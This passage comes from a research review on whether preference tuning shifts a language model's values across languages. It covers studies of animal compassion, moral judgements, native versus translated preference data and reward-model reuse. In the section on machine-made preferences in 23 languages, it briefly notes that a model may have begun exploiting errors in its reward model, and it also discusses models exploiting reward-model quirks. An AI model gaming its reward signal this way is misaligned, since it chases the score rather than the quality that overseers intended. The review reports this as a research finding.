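Even if training a stance in English shifted it equally in every language, there would be two possible explanations. English may dominate, because most training data is in English and models seem to represent concepts in a form closest to English. In that case, a change made in English would reach every language, while a change made in German would mostly stay in German. Alternatively, the languages may share so much of the network that tuning in any of them would spread to the rest.

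Weeber and colleagues consider both explanations but can't choose between them, because both predict the same result when the tuning language is English, the only one they used. A complete experiment would tune in each of the five languages and test in all five, giving a grid of 25 results with one row per tuning language. Their study fills in the English row. If only English tuning carries over strongly to other languages, the other four rows should show large shifts only in the tuning language. If tuning in any language carries over, all five rows should look much alike.

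If the effects of tuning in any language spread to others, developers who add Hindi preference data to improve a model's Hindi answers would also change its English ones. If English dominates, the Hindi data would mostly affect the Hindi answers, and later English tuning could undo that effect.

### Compassion for animals

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, June 2026) covers many more languages, but again uses only English training data. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They tested which kinds of later training would erode that compassion, rather than trying to give the model a new stance.

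Two of their models went through SFT on 5,000 English examples each, one on general helpfulness (Dolly) and the other on coding (Magicoder). Another two went through GRPO on 1,500 prompts each, one on helpfulness and the other on coding, with a reward model scoring the responses. Only the GRPO models received preference tuning in this report's sense, but the evidence on how compassion transfers between languages comes from the SFT models.

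The test, ANIMA, has 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. In one of them, a farmer asks how to deal with wild horses that are damaging pastures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers, for example on whether they recognised that animals can suffer. The average scores were:

| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
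| Before SFT | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After helpfulness SFT | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After coding SFT | 65.2% | 48.6% |

In the run that covered every language, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 32 points in English and by 26 in the other languages. The type of English training therefore had a large effect on answers in languages that training never used. The English column above comes from a separate grading of the same 30 questions, which gave a gap of 29.5 points, so regrading alone can move a gap by a few points.

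Whether helpfulness training affected English and other languages equally depends on the measure. It lowered the model's score by 24.5 points in English and 15.7 in other languages, a transfer ratio of 0.64. As a proportion of the starting score, the loss was 24.5 / 60.2 = 41% in English and 15.7 / 38.6 = 41% in other languages, a ratio of 1.00.

The case for comparing proportional changes is stronger here than for political stances, since a score of zero means the answers showed none of the qualities the test looks for. But the comparison still depends on whether we count points scored or points missed. The share of the maximum score that the model missed grew by 62% in English and by 26% in other languages, a ratio of 0.42. In log-odds, the ratio is 0.75. The questions also aren't matched across languages, and most languages have only three to ten, so the lower starting score outside English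 may partly reflect harder questions. The study is good evidence of substantial transfer but can't establish how even it was.

It's also unclear how much of the drop reflects a loss of compassion. On ANIMA's control questions, the score fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training, and two of 20 sampled outputs were garbled. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with the model getting worse in general. Incoherent answers would lower its scores in every language.

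#### The gap that vanished

The same study also tested general moral reasoning on the MORU set, and the results seem to show no transfer. On 67 English scenarios, the coding model scored 71.9% and the helpfulness model 46.4%, a gap of 25.5 points. With 67 Malay and 67 Hindi scenarios added, their overall scores were 51.2% and 52.3%, respectively.

Seawell and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Hindi, where the coding model scored 5.3 points lower than the helpfulness model. When asked in Hindi, the coding model answered in Hindi 60% of the time and the helpfulness model 23%. Hindi answers from either model scored 22 to 27 points lower than English ones, either because they were worse or because the judge graded Hindi more harshly. The coding model therefore lost points by answering in the user's language more often.

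By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole Hindi deficit. The coding model's share of answers in Hindi was 37 percentage points higher, and a penalty of 22 to 27 points on those extra answers would lower its average by 8 to 10 points. If both models had used Hindi equally often, the coding model might have been about 3 to 5 points ahead.

But the Hindi answers can't explain why the overall gap vanished, because most of it disappeared within English. The coding model led by only 2.8 points on the English scenarios in the multilingual run, compared with 25.5 on the same scenarios in the English-only run. If the English gap had stayed at 25.5, the coding model would still have led by about 6.5 points across the three languages, even with its deficit in Hindi. The English-only run repeated each scenario five times and the multilingual run three times, which is unlikely to account for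 a difference that large. Until someone explains the drop in English, this result is poor evidence that moral reasoning fails to transfer or that, as the researchers conclude, compassion is encoded more deeply across languages than reasoning is.

#### What the GRPO models add

After GRPO, the compassion score was 15.4% for the helpfulness model and 30.3% for the coding model, both well below the starting score. One label in the paper describes these scores as multilingual, but the text and an appendix show that they cover the 30 English questions. On the multilingual MORU set, the two models scored 28.0% and 25.9%, but the paper gives no separate English figures. The GRPO models therefore provide no evidence about whether compassion transfers.

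The two GRPO models also learned from different reward models, so the gap between them could come from the reward models as well as the training prompts. For English answers, the results do suggest that preference tuning can erode a value faster than SFT, since GRPO used less than a third as many examples.

### An older experiment with a different pattern

Earlier work gave less reason to expect an even shift across languages. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5, a multilingual model from before the chatbot era, on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. They tested it in 13 languages, including German and Urdu. The model learned to fill in missing stretches of text, as it had in pretraining, without any preference pairs.

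The researchers measured values by turning 237 questions from the World Values Survey into sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to "important" or "unimportant". They mostly analysed the smallest mT5, which has 0.3 billion parameters. Training on 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the test language and the text.

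How the answers changed depended mostly on the test language. Answers in Farsi changed much more than those in other languages, whatever the model had been trained on. Different questions were affected in different test languages, but within each test language, the same questions tended to be affected regardless of the tuning language, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one tuning language. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model encodes values separately for each language, which is close to the hypothesis Weeber's team later rejected for political opinions.

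A simpler possible explanation is that the training may just have disturbed the model. Bible verses and Wikipedia sentences don't take a consistent position on whether work should be interesting, so there was no particular stance to transfer. Where the two answers were nearly tied, almost any disturbance could reverse them, and different questions would be nearly tied in each language. The changes would then depend on the test language and hardly at all on the tuning language, which is the same pattern. A control model trained on shuffled or meaningless text could have tested this.

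The researchers' own analysis of the training data supports the same conclusion. They traced changed answers back to the sentences that had influenced them most. When training in two different languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes.

### Why the two studies disagree

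The experiments differ in model, training objective, subject matter and languages, so no single comparison can identify the reason.

The training objective seems the most likely explanation. DPO on manifesto statements rewards one side of every political question thousands of times, while filling gaps in Bible verses doesn't reward a political stance. Research on reasoning also suggests that the objective matters. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on two 3-billion-parameter base models and found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to other languages, whatever the training language. But models trained with German instructions often reasoned in other languages or in a mixture, and the researchers suspect that this helped. Switching languages is harmless when only the final answer to a mathematics problem counts, but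 in an experiment on values it could make a stance trained in German look as if it had transferred.

Subject matter is a weaker candidate. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used English data to move models towards the values of particular cultures, then tested them with translated questions from the same survey that Choenni and colleagues used. The models generally came closer to the survey answers in translation too, so values of this kind can transfer when the training has a consistent direction. Qwen2.5 7B is a reason for caution, because it improved slightly on the translated questions but not on the English ones. That improvement can't be a value change carried over from English, and the model may have become better at answering surveys in other languages.

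The choice of languages could matter, but Choenni and colleagues found different results in each test language even though they included German and Greek. Weeber and colleagues also note that earlier DPO in English to reduce bias and toxicity worked in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. Those results concern other behaviours, so they don't show how training a political stance in English would affect a model's answers in Urdu.

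Differences between the models could also explain the results. Three sizes of mT5, from 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters, gave the same answer about 80% of the time, so size made little difference within that range. But the largest of them is less than half the size of Phi 3.5, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Testing the politically tuned versions of Llama and Phi on carefully adapted statements in Farsi, Korean and Urdu would separate these explanations with little extra work.

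### Tuning in a language other than English

Several experiments from 2026 tune in languages other than English, but each lacks something that a test of stance would need.

*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering every pairing of tuning and test language. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately in English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi and Malay, and tested each version in all six. The model had to judge whether an action was acceptable from the viewpoint of a character whose values the prompt described. The researchers kept the model's own explanations that reached the correct verdict and trained it on those, so this was SFT. The scores measure how well the model applies someone else's values, not its own stance.

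Transfer was very uneven. Training in Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points and the Hindi score by 2.1, a transfer ratio of 0.21, while the Chinese score fell by 0.4. Training in Hindi also raised the Korean score by 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that shared word order matters more than shared culture, since Korean and Hindi both put the verb last, while training in Chinese or Korean did little to raise the score in the other. This explanation is tentative because it rests on six languages and effects of about two points. Training in English or Chinese lowered the score in the training language itself, so there was no gain to transfer.

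Neither these results nor those of *GRPO Beyond English* fit a simple version of English dominance. In that paper, much of the improvement in reasoning spread to other languages whichever language was used for training. Training in the test language generally worked best, though, and Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages.

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) used DPO to train models on preferences about Arab culture and tested them in Arabic and English. Adding its new dataset, ArabPref, to an existing one, CARE, gave the best cultural score in English, while CARE alone gave the best overall average in Arabic. Preference data about a non-Western culture can therefore affect English answers, and the effect can be more visible in English than in Arabic. But the test was multiple choice and rewarded culturally appropriate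 answers, so a higher score may reflect knowledge of Arab customs more than a change in values.

A Slovak experiment shows that two parts of the same behaviour can transfer differently. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) used Slovak data to give a model a Socratic style, with short replies that end in a question, and tested it in seven languages. Replies averaged fewer than six words in every language. The model asked questions much less consistently. It asked none in ten German or ten Portuguese replies, and it did not ask them reliably in Slovak either. The experiment tested a style rather than a value, and the samples are tiny. A model that asks a question in about a quarter of its replies could still ask none in a sample of ten.

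*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) comes closest to supplying the missing test. The researchers wrote dilemmas that set honesty, justice and respect for autonomy against one another, and machine-translated them from English into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The researchers used SFT and DPO to teach Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to put one value above another, training separately in each language.

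Both methods worked in all five languages. The models chose the intended option more than 98% of the time on new machine-written dilemmas, and SFT models did so more than 90% of the time on dilemmas written by people. Tuning a stance directly in Hindi or Arabic is evidently possible, even in very small models, and it may work better than instructions. When told to put honesty above justice, GPT-5 mini did so in 86% of English dilemmas but only 62% of Hindi ones, slightly less often than with no instruction.

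Agarwal and Choudhury report results only for models tested in the language of their training. The Hindi-tuned models could also be tested on the parallel dilemmas that already exist in Arabic, Chinese and English. The untuned models would make a poor baseline because they tended to pick the first option whatever it was, so a gain in Arabic after Hindi tuning could mean only that the model had learned to read both options. The left- and right-wing manifesto datasets solved this problem by providing opposite stances to train on. Similarly, two models could be tuned in Hindi towards opposite priorities and their answers compared in Arabic. Both would have learned the format equally well, so any consistent difference between them would come from the stance.

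## Preference data in several languages and whose judgements it carries

Translating English preference pairs into Hindi changes the text a model trains on, but not which response is labelled as preferred. If American annotators preferred the answer that opposed expanding welfare, the translated pair still trains the model to favour that answer. A developer could use the name "Hindi preference data" both for these translations and for choices that Hindi speakers in Lucknow made between answers in Hindi, but only the choices made in Lucknow contain information about what Hindi speakers prefer.

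The people who judge the answers determine which ones training makes more likely. Training changes the model's answers directly in the language of the preference data, and can change them in other languages only as a side effect. An experiment that replaces American judgements of English text with Indian judgements of Hindi text changes both the judges and the language, so it can't show which of them changed the model's values.

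| Kind of data | Language of the text | Who chose the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs | Any | Whoever judged the English original |
| Machine-judged pairs | Any | A reward model or a chatbot |
| Native-speaker pairs | The speakers' own | People from the society in question |
| International pairs in English | English | People from several societies |

These kinds overlap. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so an Arabic translation of it carries GPT-4's preferences, not those of any English-speaking public. PRISM, a dataset about contested topics, is an example of the kind in the last row. Its 1,500 annotators have varied backgrounds, but only 1% of its comparisons are in a language other than English, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026).

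### Japanese and Anglophone moral judgements

In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) varied the judges and the language separately. The Japanese judgements came from JCommonsenseMorality (JCM), a set of short sentences that crowd workers in Japan labelled as morally wrong or not wrong. The workers labelled ignoring a supervisor's dedicated advice and reselling merchandise as wrong, but not setting off firecrackers in an empty place. The Anglophone judgements came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, who labelled the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, an older dataset whose procedure was reused for JCM.

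Jinnai machine-translated each set into the other language. This gave four training sets of 14,000 sentences, one for each combination of judges and language. The experiment used three Japanese chat models. CALM2 (7 billion parameters) and llm-jp (13 billion) learned Japanese and English from scratch, while Swallow (7 billion) is a version of Llama 2 with extra Japanese pretraining. Each model went through DPO with the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. Their accuracy on new JCM sentences was:

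| Tuning data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.568 |
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Japanese judgements, in English | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.763 |
| Anglophone judgements, in Japanese | 0.491 | 0.632 | 0.755 |
| Anglophone judgements, in English | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.708 |

All three models learned more about Japanese morality from Japanese judgements in English than from Anglophone judgements in Japanese. Jinnai concludes that transfer between cultures may be harder than transfer between languages.

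This effect varies a lot between the models. Averaged over the two text languages, Japanese judgements beat Anglophone ones by 22 points for CALM2, 8 for llm-jp and 4 for Swallow. Averaged over the two groups of judges, Japanese text beat English text by 3, 1 and 3 points respectively. The judges clearly mattered more than the language for CALM2. For Swallow they mattered about as much, and the comparison behind the conclusion is 0.763 against 0.755, with no error bars.

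#### Is it really the judges?

The biggest weakness of the design is that JCM and ETHICS contain different sentences. A model tuned on JCM is trained on the kinds of situation that Japanese crowd workers describe, and the test contains more of them. Models usually do best on test items from the collection they were trained on, even when nobody disagrees about the answers. The two projects also recruited their annotators through different crowdsourcing sites. To isolate the effect of the annotators' judgements, researchers would need Japanese and American annotators to label the same sentences.

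The results on the ETHICS test sentences, which stayed in English, don't consistently fit a simple division between two national moralities either. CALM2's results do fit, with an accuracy of 0.783 after tuning on the English ETHICS data and 0.466 after tuning on JCM in Japanese. But Swallow was more accurate after tuning on JCM in Japanese (0.788) than after tuning on ETHICS itself (0.661). Jinnai suggests that Swallow generalizes well between languages because it began as a mostly English model. That could explain why Japanese training helped with English sentences, but not why it helped more than English training did.

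The third model, llm-jp, scored 0.309 on ETHICS before tuning and at most 0.409 after it. Guessing between the two labels would score about 0.5. Scores this far below chance suggest that many outputs contained no usable answer or that the model reversed the labels, so they aren't evidence about its moral views. Every ETHICS prompt also mixed two languages. Jinnai wrote all the instructions in Japanese, even for English sentences, because the models couldn't keep to the answer format when prompted in English.

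The baseline weakens all the before-and-after comparisons. An untuned model was given three worked examples in its prompt, while a tuned one had been trained on thousands. Some of the rise from 0.556 to 0.784 may come from the model learning what the task was. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no tuning on JCM, scored 0.757. Comparisons among the four tuned versions of a model are sounder, because all four had been trained on the format. Comparing two models tuned towards opposite verdicts, as in the left- and right-wing experiment, would have been better still.

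Machine translation is another possible cause of the differences. The two mixed training sets were translated by a program, while the other two were originals. CALM2 and llm-jp both did worse on JCM after training on ETHICS in Japanese than after training on it in English, although the test was in Japanese. Translation errors would explain this. They would also have lowered the scores for JCM in English, so the true drop from training in the "wrong" language may be smaller than the one in the table.

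#### General preferences instead of moral ones

Few developers tune a chatbot on moral labels, so Jinnai also tested a more typical setup. A program translated real users' English prompts from Chatbot Arena into Japanese, and CALM2 wrote two Japanese responses to each. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project then chose between them. The messages used to train that reward model were about 40% English, 40% Spanish and 0.4% Japanese. Jinnai therefore tuned CALM2 on Japanese text using preferences that came mostly from English and Spanish speakers.

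After DPO on these pairs, CALM2's accuracy on JCM rose from 0.556 to 0.721, about 72% of the gain it had made from training on JCM itself. Its average score on a Japanese test of general chatbot ability rose from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10. According to the paper's conclusion, accuracy improved on both moral tests, but its table shows a fall on ETHICS from 0.754 to 0.612.

Jinnai acknowledges the fall and suggests that training on Japanese text had damaged the model's English. This is plausible, though CALM2 kept an ETHICS accuracy of 0.775 after training on the Japanese translation of ETHICS. That training covered the same kind of content as the test, which could have hidden some damage. The fall is therefore weak evidence that CALM2 had moved away from Anglophone morality.

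The rise on JCM is just as hard to interpret. It was larger than the rise from Japanese moral judgements in English, although nobody had chosen the general pairs for their moral content. These societies may all share much of everyday morality. The reward model's results support this, since it scored the acceptable sentence above the wrong one in 69% of JCM pairs despite having seen almost no Japanese. Or CALM2 may just have become better at following Japanese instructions, and so at giving a verdict when asked for one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It does show that English-derived preferences can improve a model's score on a test of Japanese morality, though the model still scored 6 points below the version trained on JCM.

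### Machine-made preferences in 23 languages

Also in 2024, Dang and colleagues tried to cover many languages at once by leaving out human judges. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages of Aya 23 8B. For each translated prompt, an older model, Command, wrote a response in English, which a program then translated, and a newer model, Command R+, wrote one directly in the target language. A reward model from Cohere, the company that made all these models, ranked the two responses.

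The translated response lost 91% of the time, so outside English the pairs mainly trained Aya to write like a fluent model rather than a translation. This is useful for people who read Hindi or Turkish, but the pairs contain no judgements by Hindi or Turkish speakers.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from the reward model. DPO is an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an online method, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and the reward model scores them. Here Aya wrote two responses to each prompt, and the score of each served as the baseline for the other. The table gives win rate minus loss rate against the original Aya, in percentage points, for languages that the preference data did not include:

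| Tuning languages, 50,000 prompts in total | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish, Portuguese | 3.8 | 19.4 |

The rows average over slightly different languages, since 22 were absent from the English data and 18 from the five-language data. Even so, online training carried over much better than offline training. Training in other languages also carried over to English. With RLOO, the five-language data raised the English margin from 9 points to 25, although it had only a fifth as many English prompts. With DPO, however, dividing the same budget among all 23 languages reduced the English margin from 18.5 points to 8. More data per language helped DPO but not RLOO, whose results got worse early in the largest run, possibly because Aya had begun to exploit errors in the reward model.

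None of these numbers measures a value. The test used 200 instructions per language, from a set whose makers had avoided culturally specific and geographic references. Avoiding them makes the comparison of 23 languages fairer but removes many of the questions on which societies differ. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so a win in Hindi means that GPT-4 Turbo chose that response. The reward model used in training agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of comparisons, so the two are a poor substitute for the judgements of people who speak 23 different languages.

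A win rate also doesn't measure which way a model's values shift. A model could move from opposing welfare to supporting it and still win half of its comparisons. Most of the direct experiments on stances used DPO, so the strong results for RLOO are a reason to test whether online training spreads value changes further than DPO does, though they aren't evidence that it does.

### What native speakers judged

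Replacing the machine with native speakers solves only part of the problem, because the outcome also depends on what they judge. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts written in Indonesian. Two groups of native speakers rated five models' responses to each prompt for relevance and fluency, then picked the response they liked best. This produced 4,099 preference pairs in ten categories, including mathematics, coding, summaries and safety.

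The text and the annotators are both Indonesian, but an Indonesian and an American could easily agree on which answer is more relevant. Wiyono and colleagues didn't tune a model on the data, so their work doesn't show how it would affect a model's values. They tested whether 12 language models and reward models could predict the annotators' choices. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 83% on creative writing but only from 58% to 71% on safety, where guessing would give 50%. Safety is the category closest to values, so machine judges may be least reliable on the judgements that matter most to a developer interested in values.

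The language of the instructions also affected the judging. When the researchers translated the judging instructions into Indonesian and kept the answers the same, GPT-4.1's agreement with the annotators fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. If GPT-4.1 labels an Indonesian dataset, its choices could therefore depend on the language of the developer's instructions.

#### Judging cultural fit

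The dataset in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about things like proverbs, social norms and what locals take for granted. Native speakers scored nine models' responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fit the culture. The highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to each question formed a pair for DPO.

The comparison with translated data is the most useful part. The researchers tuned the same four models on Arabic and Chinese translations of UltraFeedback. GPT-4o then scored all the models' answers to new cultural questions by their closeness to a human reference answer:

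| Model | Arabic: before | Translated data | Native data | Chinese: before | Translated data | Native data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

Native data gave better results than translated data in seven of the eight comparisons. The native Arabic set had only about a third as many pairs as the translated one, while the two Chinese sets were nearly the same size. But in Arabic, the translated data already produced most of the gain for two of the models and all of it for Llama 3.1 8B.

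As in the Japanese experiment, the datasets differ in more than their judges, since the native data consists of questions about culture while UltraFeedback covers all kinds of topics. Another run by Guo and colleagues comes closer to isolating the judges' effect. It used the same cultural questions with MAPO, a method that derives preferences from the model's own signals instead of people's ratings. Across four models and three languages, DPO on the human ratings scored higher than MAPO in 9 of 12 cases, and its average over all 12 was about 0.1 points higher. The two methods differ in other ways too, but this suggests that much of the benefit came from the questions and less from the people who judged the answers.

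Scores for opinion and social norms, the two of the five categories that sound like values, measure how close an answer is to a reference answer. The "opinion" questions ask for an interpretation of something in the culture. After tuning on the native data, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 4.16 to 5.90 on Chinese opinion questions and from 4.62 to 5.36 on Chinese social norms. A model can describe a norm about deference to parents more accurately without favoring deference any more than before. Guo and colleagues also tested the tuned models on each culture in its own language, so their scores don't show whether Arabic judgements changed what a model writes in English.

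Native judgements can't make up for missing knowledge either. Training on them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 3.11. A version of the same model with extra Japanese pretraining and instruction tuning scored 5.69 before it was trained on any of those judgements.

Only nine native speakers supplied the main ratings: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. Another nine people rated small samples, and agreement was high. That makes the ratings reliable, but two annotators are too few to represent the Arab world. Students living abroad wrote the new questions on norms and commonsense. They may notice more about their own culture than people who never left, and may also see it differently.

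### The answers on offer

Recruiting thousands of judges doesn't help if all the responses they see express the same values. Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, argue that the responses usually do. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited participants who were nationally representative in age, gender, education and region.

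Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a blog post or advice on talking to their mother, and chose among four responses to each. Three were designed to differ along a value dimension, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values (religion, family and authority) with secular-rational ones. The other contrasts survival values, which put economic and physical security first, with self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance.

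The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, the newest from early 2025, and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the answers were secular-rational and self-expressive. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

That figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, though people chose it often, 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues exclude it because it usually resembled one of the other three responses, which gave participants two options of the same kind. The reason is fair, but the exclusion also discards the cases in which people liked what a model ordinarily writes. When those choices were included, preferences moved towards self-expression, though many people in all five countries remained on the survival side.

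#### English against Hindi

The 21 models also answered in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Their answers in the three European languages leaned the same way as in English, with a little more spread. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, was almost equally accurate on a set of labelled responses in Hindi and English (about 80% on one dimension and 88 to 89% on the other), so weaker judging in Hindi probably doesn't explain the shift.

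In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an introduction to an essay on the importance of Wikipedia. The English version mentions civic engagement and inclusivity, while the Hindi version mentions free access, neutrality and saving time. This is only one response in each language, and the Hindi one is plainer and more repetitive, so some of the contrast may come from weaker writing. The wider pattern is better evidence that values can differ between languages in a finished chat model. But without scores from before preference tuning, nobody can tell whether the tuning created the difference, reduced it or left it unchanged.

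#### Varied answers make values learnable

Preference tuning is limited when the responses being compared express similar values. If none of them expresses traditional values, a judge who holds those values cannot show it by choosing among them. When a model wrote four ordinary responses to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling.

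To test whether this mattered for tuning, they took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o always prefer the response closest to a chosen value. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B with SFT followed by DPO. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o found the tuned model closer to the target value than the original, so 0.5 means no change:

| Target value | Ordinary responses, one model | Ordinary responses, 21 models | Deliberately varied responses |
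|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Survival | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |
| Secular-rational | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |
| Self-expression | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |

These win rates measure a value, unlike a win rate for helpfulness, because the judge had to compare the answers on that value. With ordinary responses, DPO hardly moved the model towards traditional values, even though every label favored them. Responses from 21 different models moved it only slightly more. This fits the finding by Bhatia's team that preference tuning changes stances when the two responses in a pair differ in values. It also means a model trained on a Hindi dataset with Hindi-speaking judges could learn almost nothing about the judges' values if the responses all came from one model, as they usually do.

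The result is narrower in scope than the wider project. The prompts were almost all in English, and GPT-4o made the choices, so the experiment doesn't show how Hindi speakers' judgements would change a model's Hindi answers.

#### The Community Alignment dataset

The same team used varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries of the survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Annotators compared responses to prepared prompts, which excluded politics, and then wrote their own prompts about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics.

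This data reflects what people in these countries prefer far better than translated pairs do, but it isn't representative. Every annotator needed some English, because the instructions and the annotators' written explanations of their choices were in English. This excludes Hindi speakers who know no English, whose values are also the least likely to have reached a model through English data. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about four in five had completed post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues offer subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total, but they couldn't balance education.

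The paper's tuning experiments don't use these human choices. Community Alignment could be used to test whether the judgements of people in India affect a model differently from those of people in the United States, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### Disagreement within a country

The survey suggests that people in the same society mostly don't share preferences on everyday requests, although the phrases "Japanese judgements" and "Hindi speakers' preferences" have so far implied that they do. The two value dimensions explained little of the variation between the five countries, while people within each country differed widely. Zhang and colleagues think the dimensions explained so little because the requests were everyday ones, since the same dimensions do separate countries when surveys ask about God, abortion or national pride. The choice of individual annotators may therefore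 matter more than their nationality for a request to plan a trip, while both could matter for a question about abortion.

Most pipelines reduce several annotators' choices to one label, which hides this disagreement. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on value judgements from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, for a competition on representing several societies in one model. Five Indonesian citizens had answered each of the 366 Indonesian questions, and on 72 of them two answers tied for the most votes. Accuracy was 0.651 when the model was trained on the majority answer and 0.689 when it was trained on all five votes as separate examples. Keeping every vote also made the training set five times larger, which may explain some of the gain.

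The competition entry also bears on whether one society's judgements overwrite another's. A single set of added parameters, trained on all three countries together, averaged 0.796, against 0.770 for separate sets for each country. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared version had 85 extra Sinhala questions. Without them it still scored 0.873 on the Sri Lankan test, against 0.834 for the separate version, and the Chinese score was almost the same either way. At least in this format, training on Chinese judgements didn't lower the Sri Lankan score.

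Some judgements shouldn't need a separate version for each country. Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) released a set of prompts in eight languages that, according to Zhang and colleagues, separates requests that are harmful everywhere from those that are harmful only in a particular culture. This distinction helps in deciding where to spend money on annotators. English-speaking annotators can recognise a request for help with a poisoning, so translating their judgements loses little. But they may see nothing wrong with a joke that would provoke violence in another country, and translating their judgements won't supply the knowledge they lack.

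A model also needs information about whose standards apply. In the three-country competition entry, every prompt specified the value at stake and the society whose judgement the model should give. An ordinary user who asks in Indonesian whether to put an ageing parent in a care home gives no such instruction. The language is then the model's only clue, and the user may be a student in Jakarta, a farmer in Sulawesi or an Indonesian nurse in Amsterdam.

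## One English reward model or one for each language

To improve a chatbot's Korean answers, a developer can have it write several responses to each Korean prompt and train it to make the better ones more likely, but this requires a way to score the responses.

A developer tuning a language model in Korean can reuse a reward model trained on English preference pairs. Most reward models start as a copy of a multilingual language model, so they can process Korean text even if all their preference pairs were in English. The developer can instead train a Korean reward model, which requires Korean preference pairs. To get them, the developer can pay Korean speakers to compare Korean answers or machine-translate English pairs. Machine translation is far cheaper, and researchers have usually used it.

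English reward models have done surprisingly well in these comparisons. But the tests mostly check whether a reward model can identify a correct or well-written answer in another language. They rarely check whether its scores match what speakers of that language value.

### Reusing rewards across languages

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that a reward model trained in one language can improve a model writing in another. They trained reward models on people's ratings of summaries in six languages and of chatbot replies in three. They then applied them through reinforcement learning, which changes the writing model, and through best-of-n sampling, which has the unchanged model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

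In the best case, human judges preferred the improved answers to the original model's in more than 70% of comparisons. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the language of the answers, and English was often the best language to train it in. Wu and colleagues suspect that a same-language reward model picks up quirks of its training data, such as high scores for certain words, which the writing model learns to exploit. A model writing in Spanish can't easily exploit a bonus for English words. Their direct evidence for this is thin, since simple word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model worked in its own language and 63% when it didn't.

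This study used ratings from different judges in each language, but people in Russia and Vietnam probably agree about what makes a good summary. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a good English answer is still good after translation. They add that judgements may differ more between languages on culture-specific tasks.

### English ahead by 3 to 6 points

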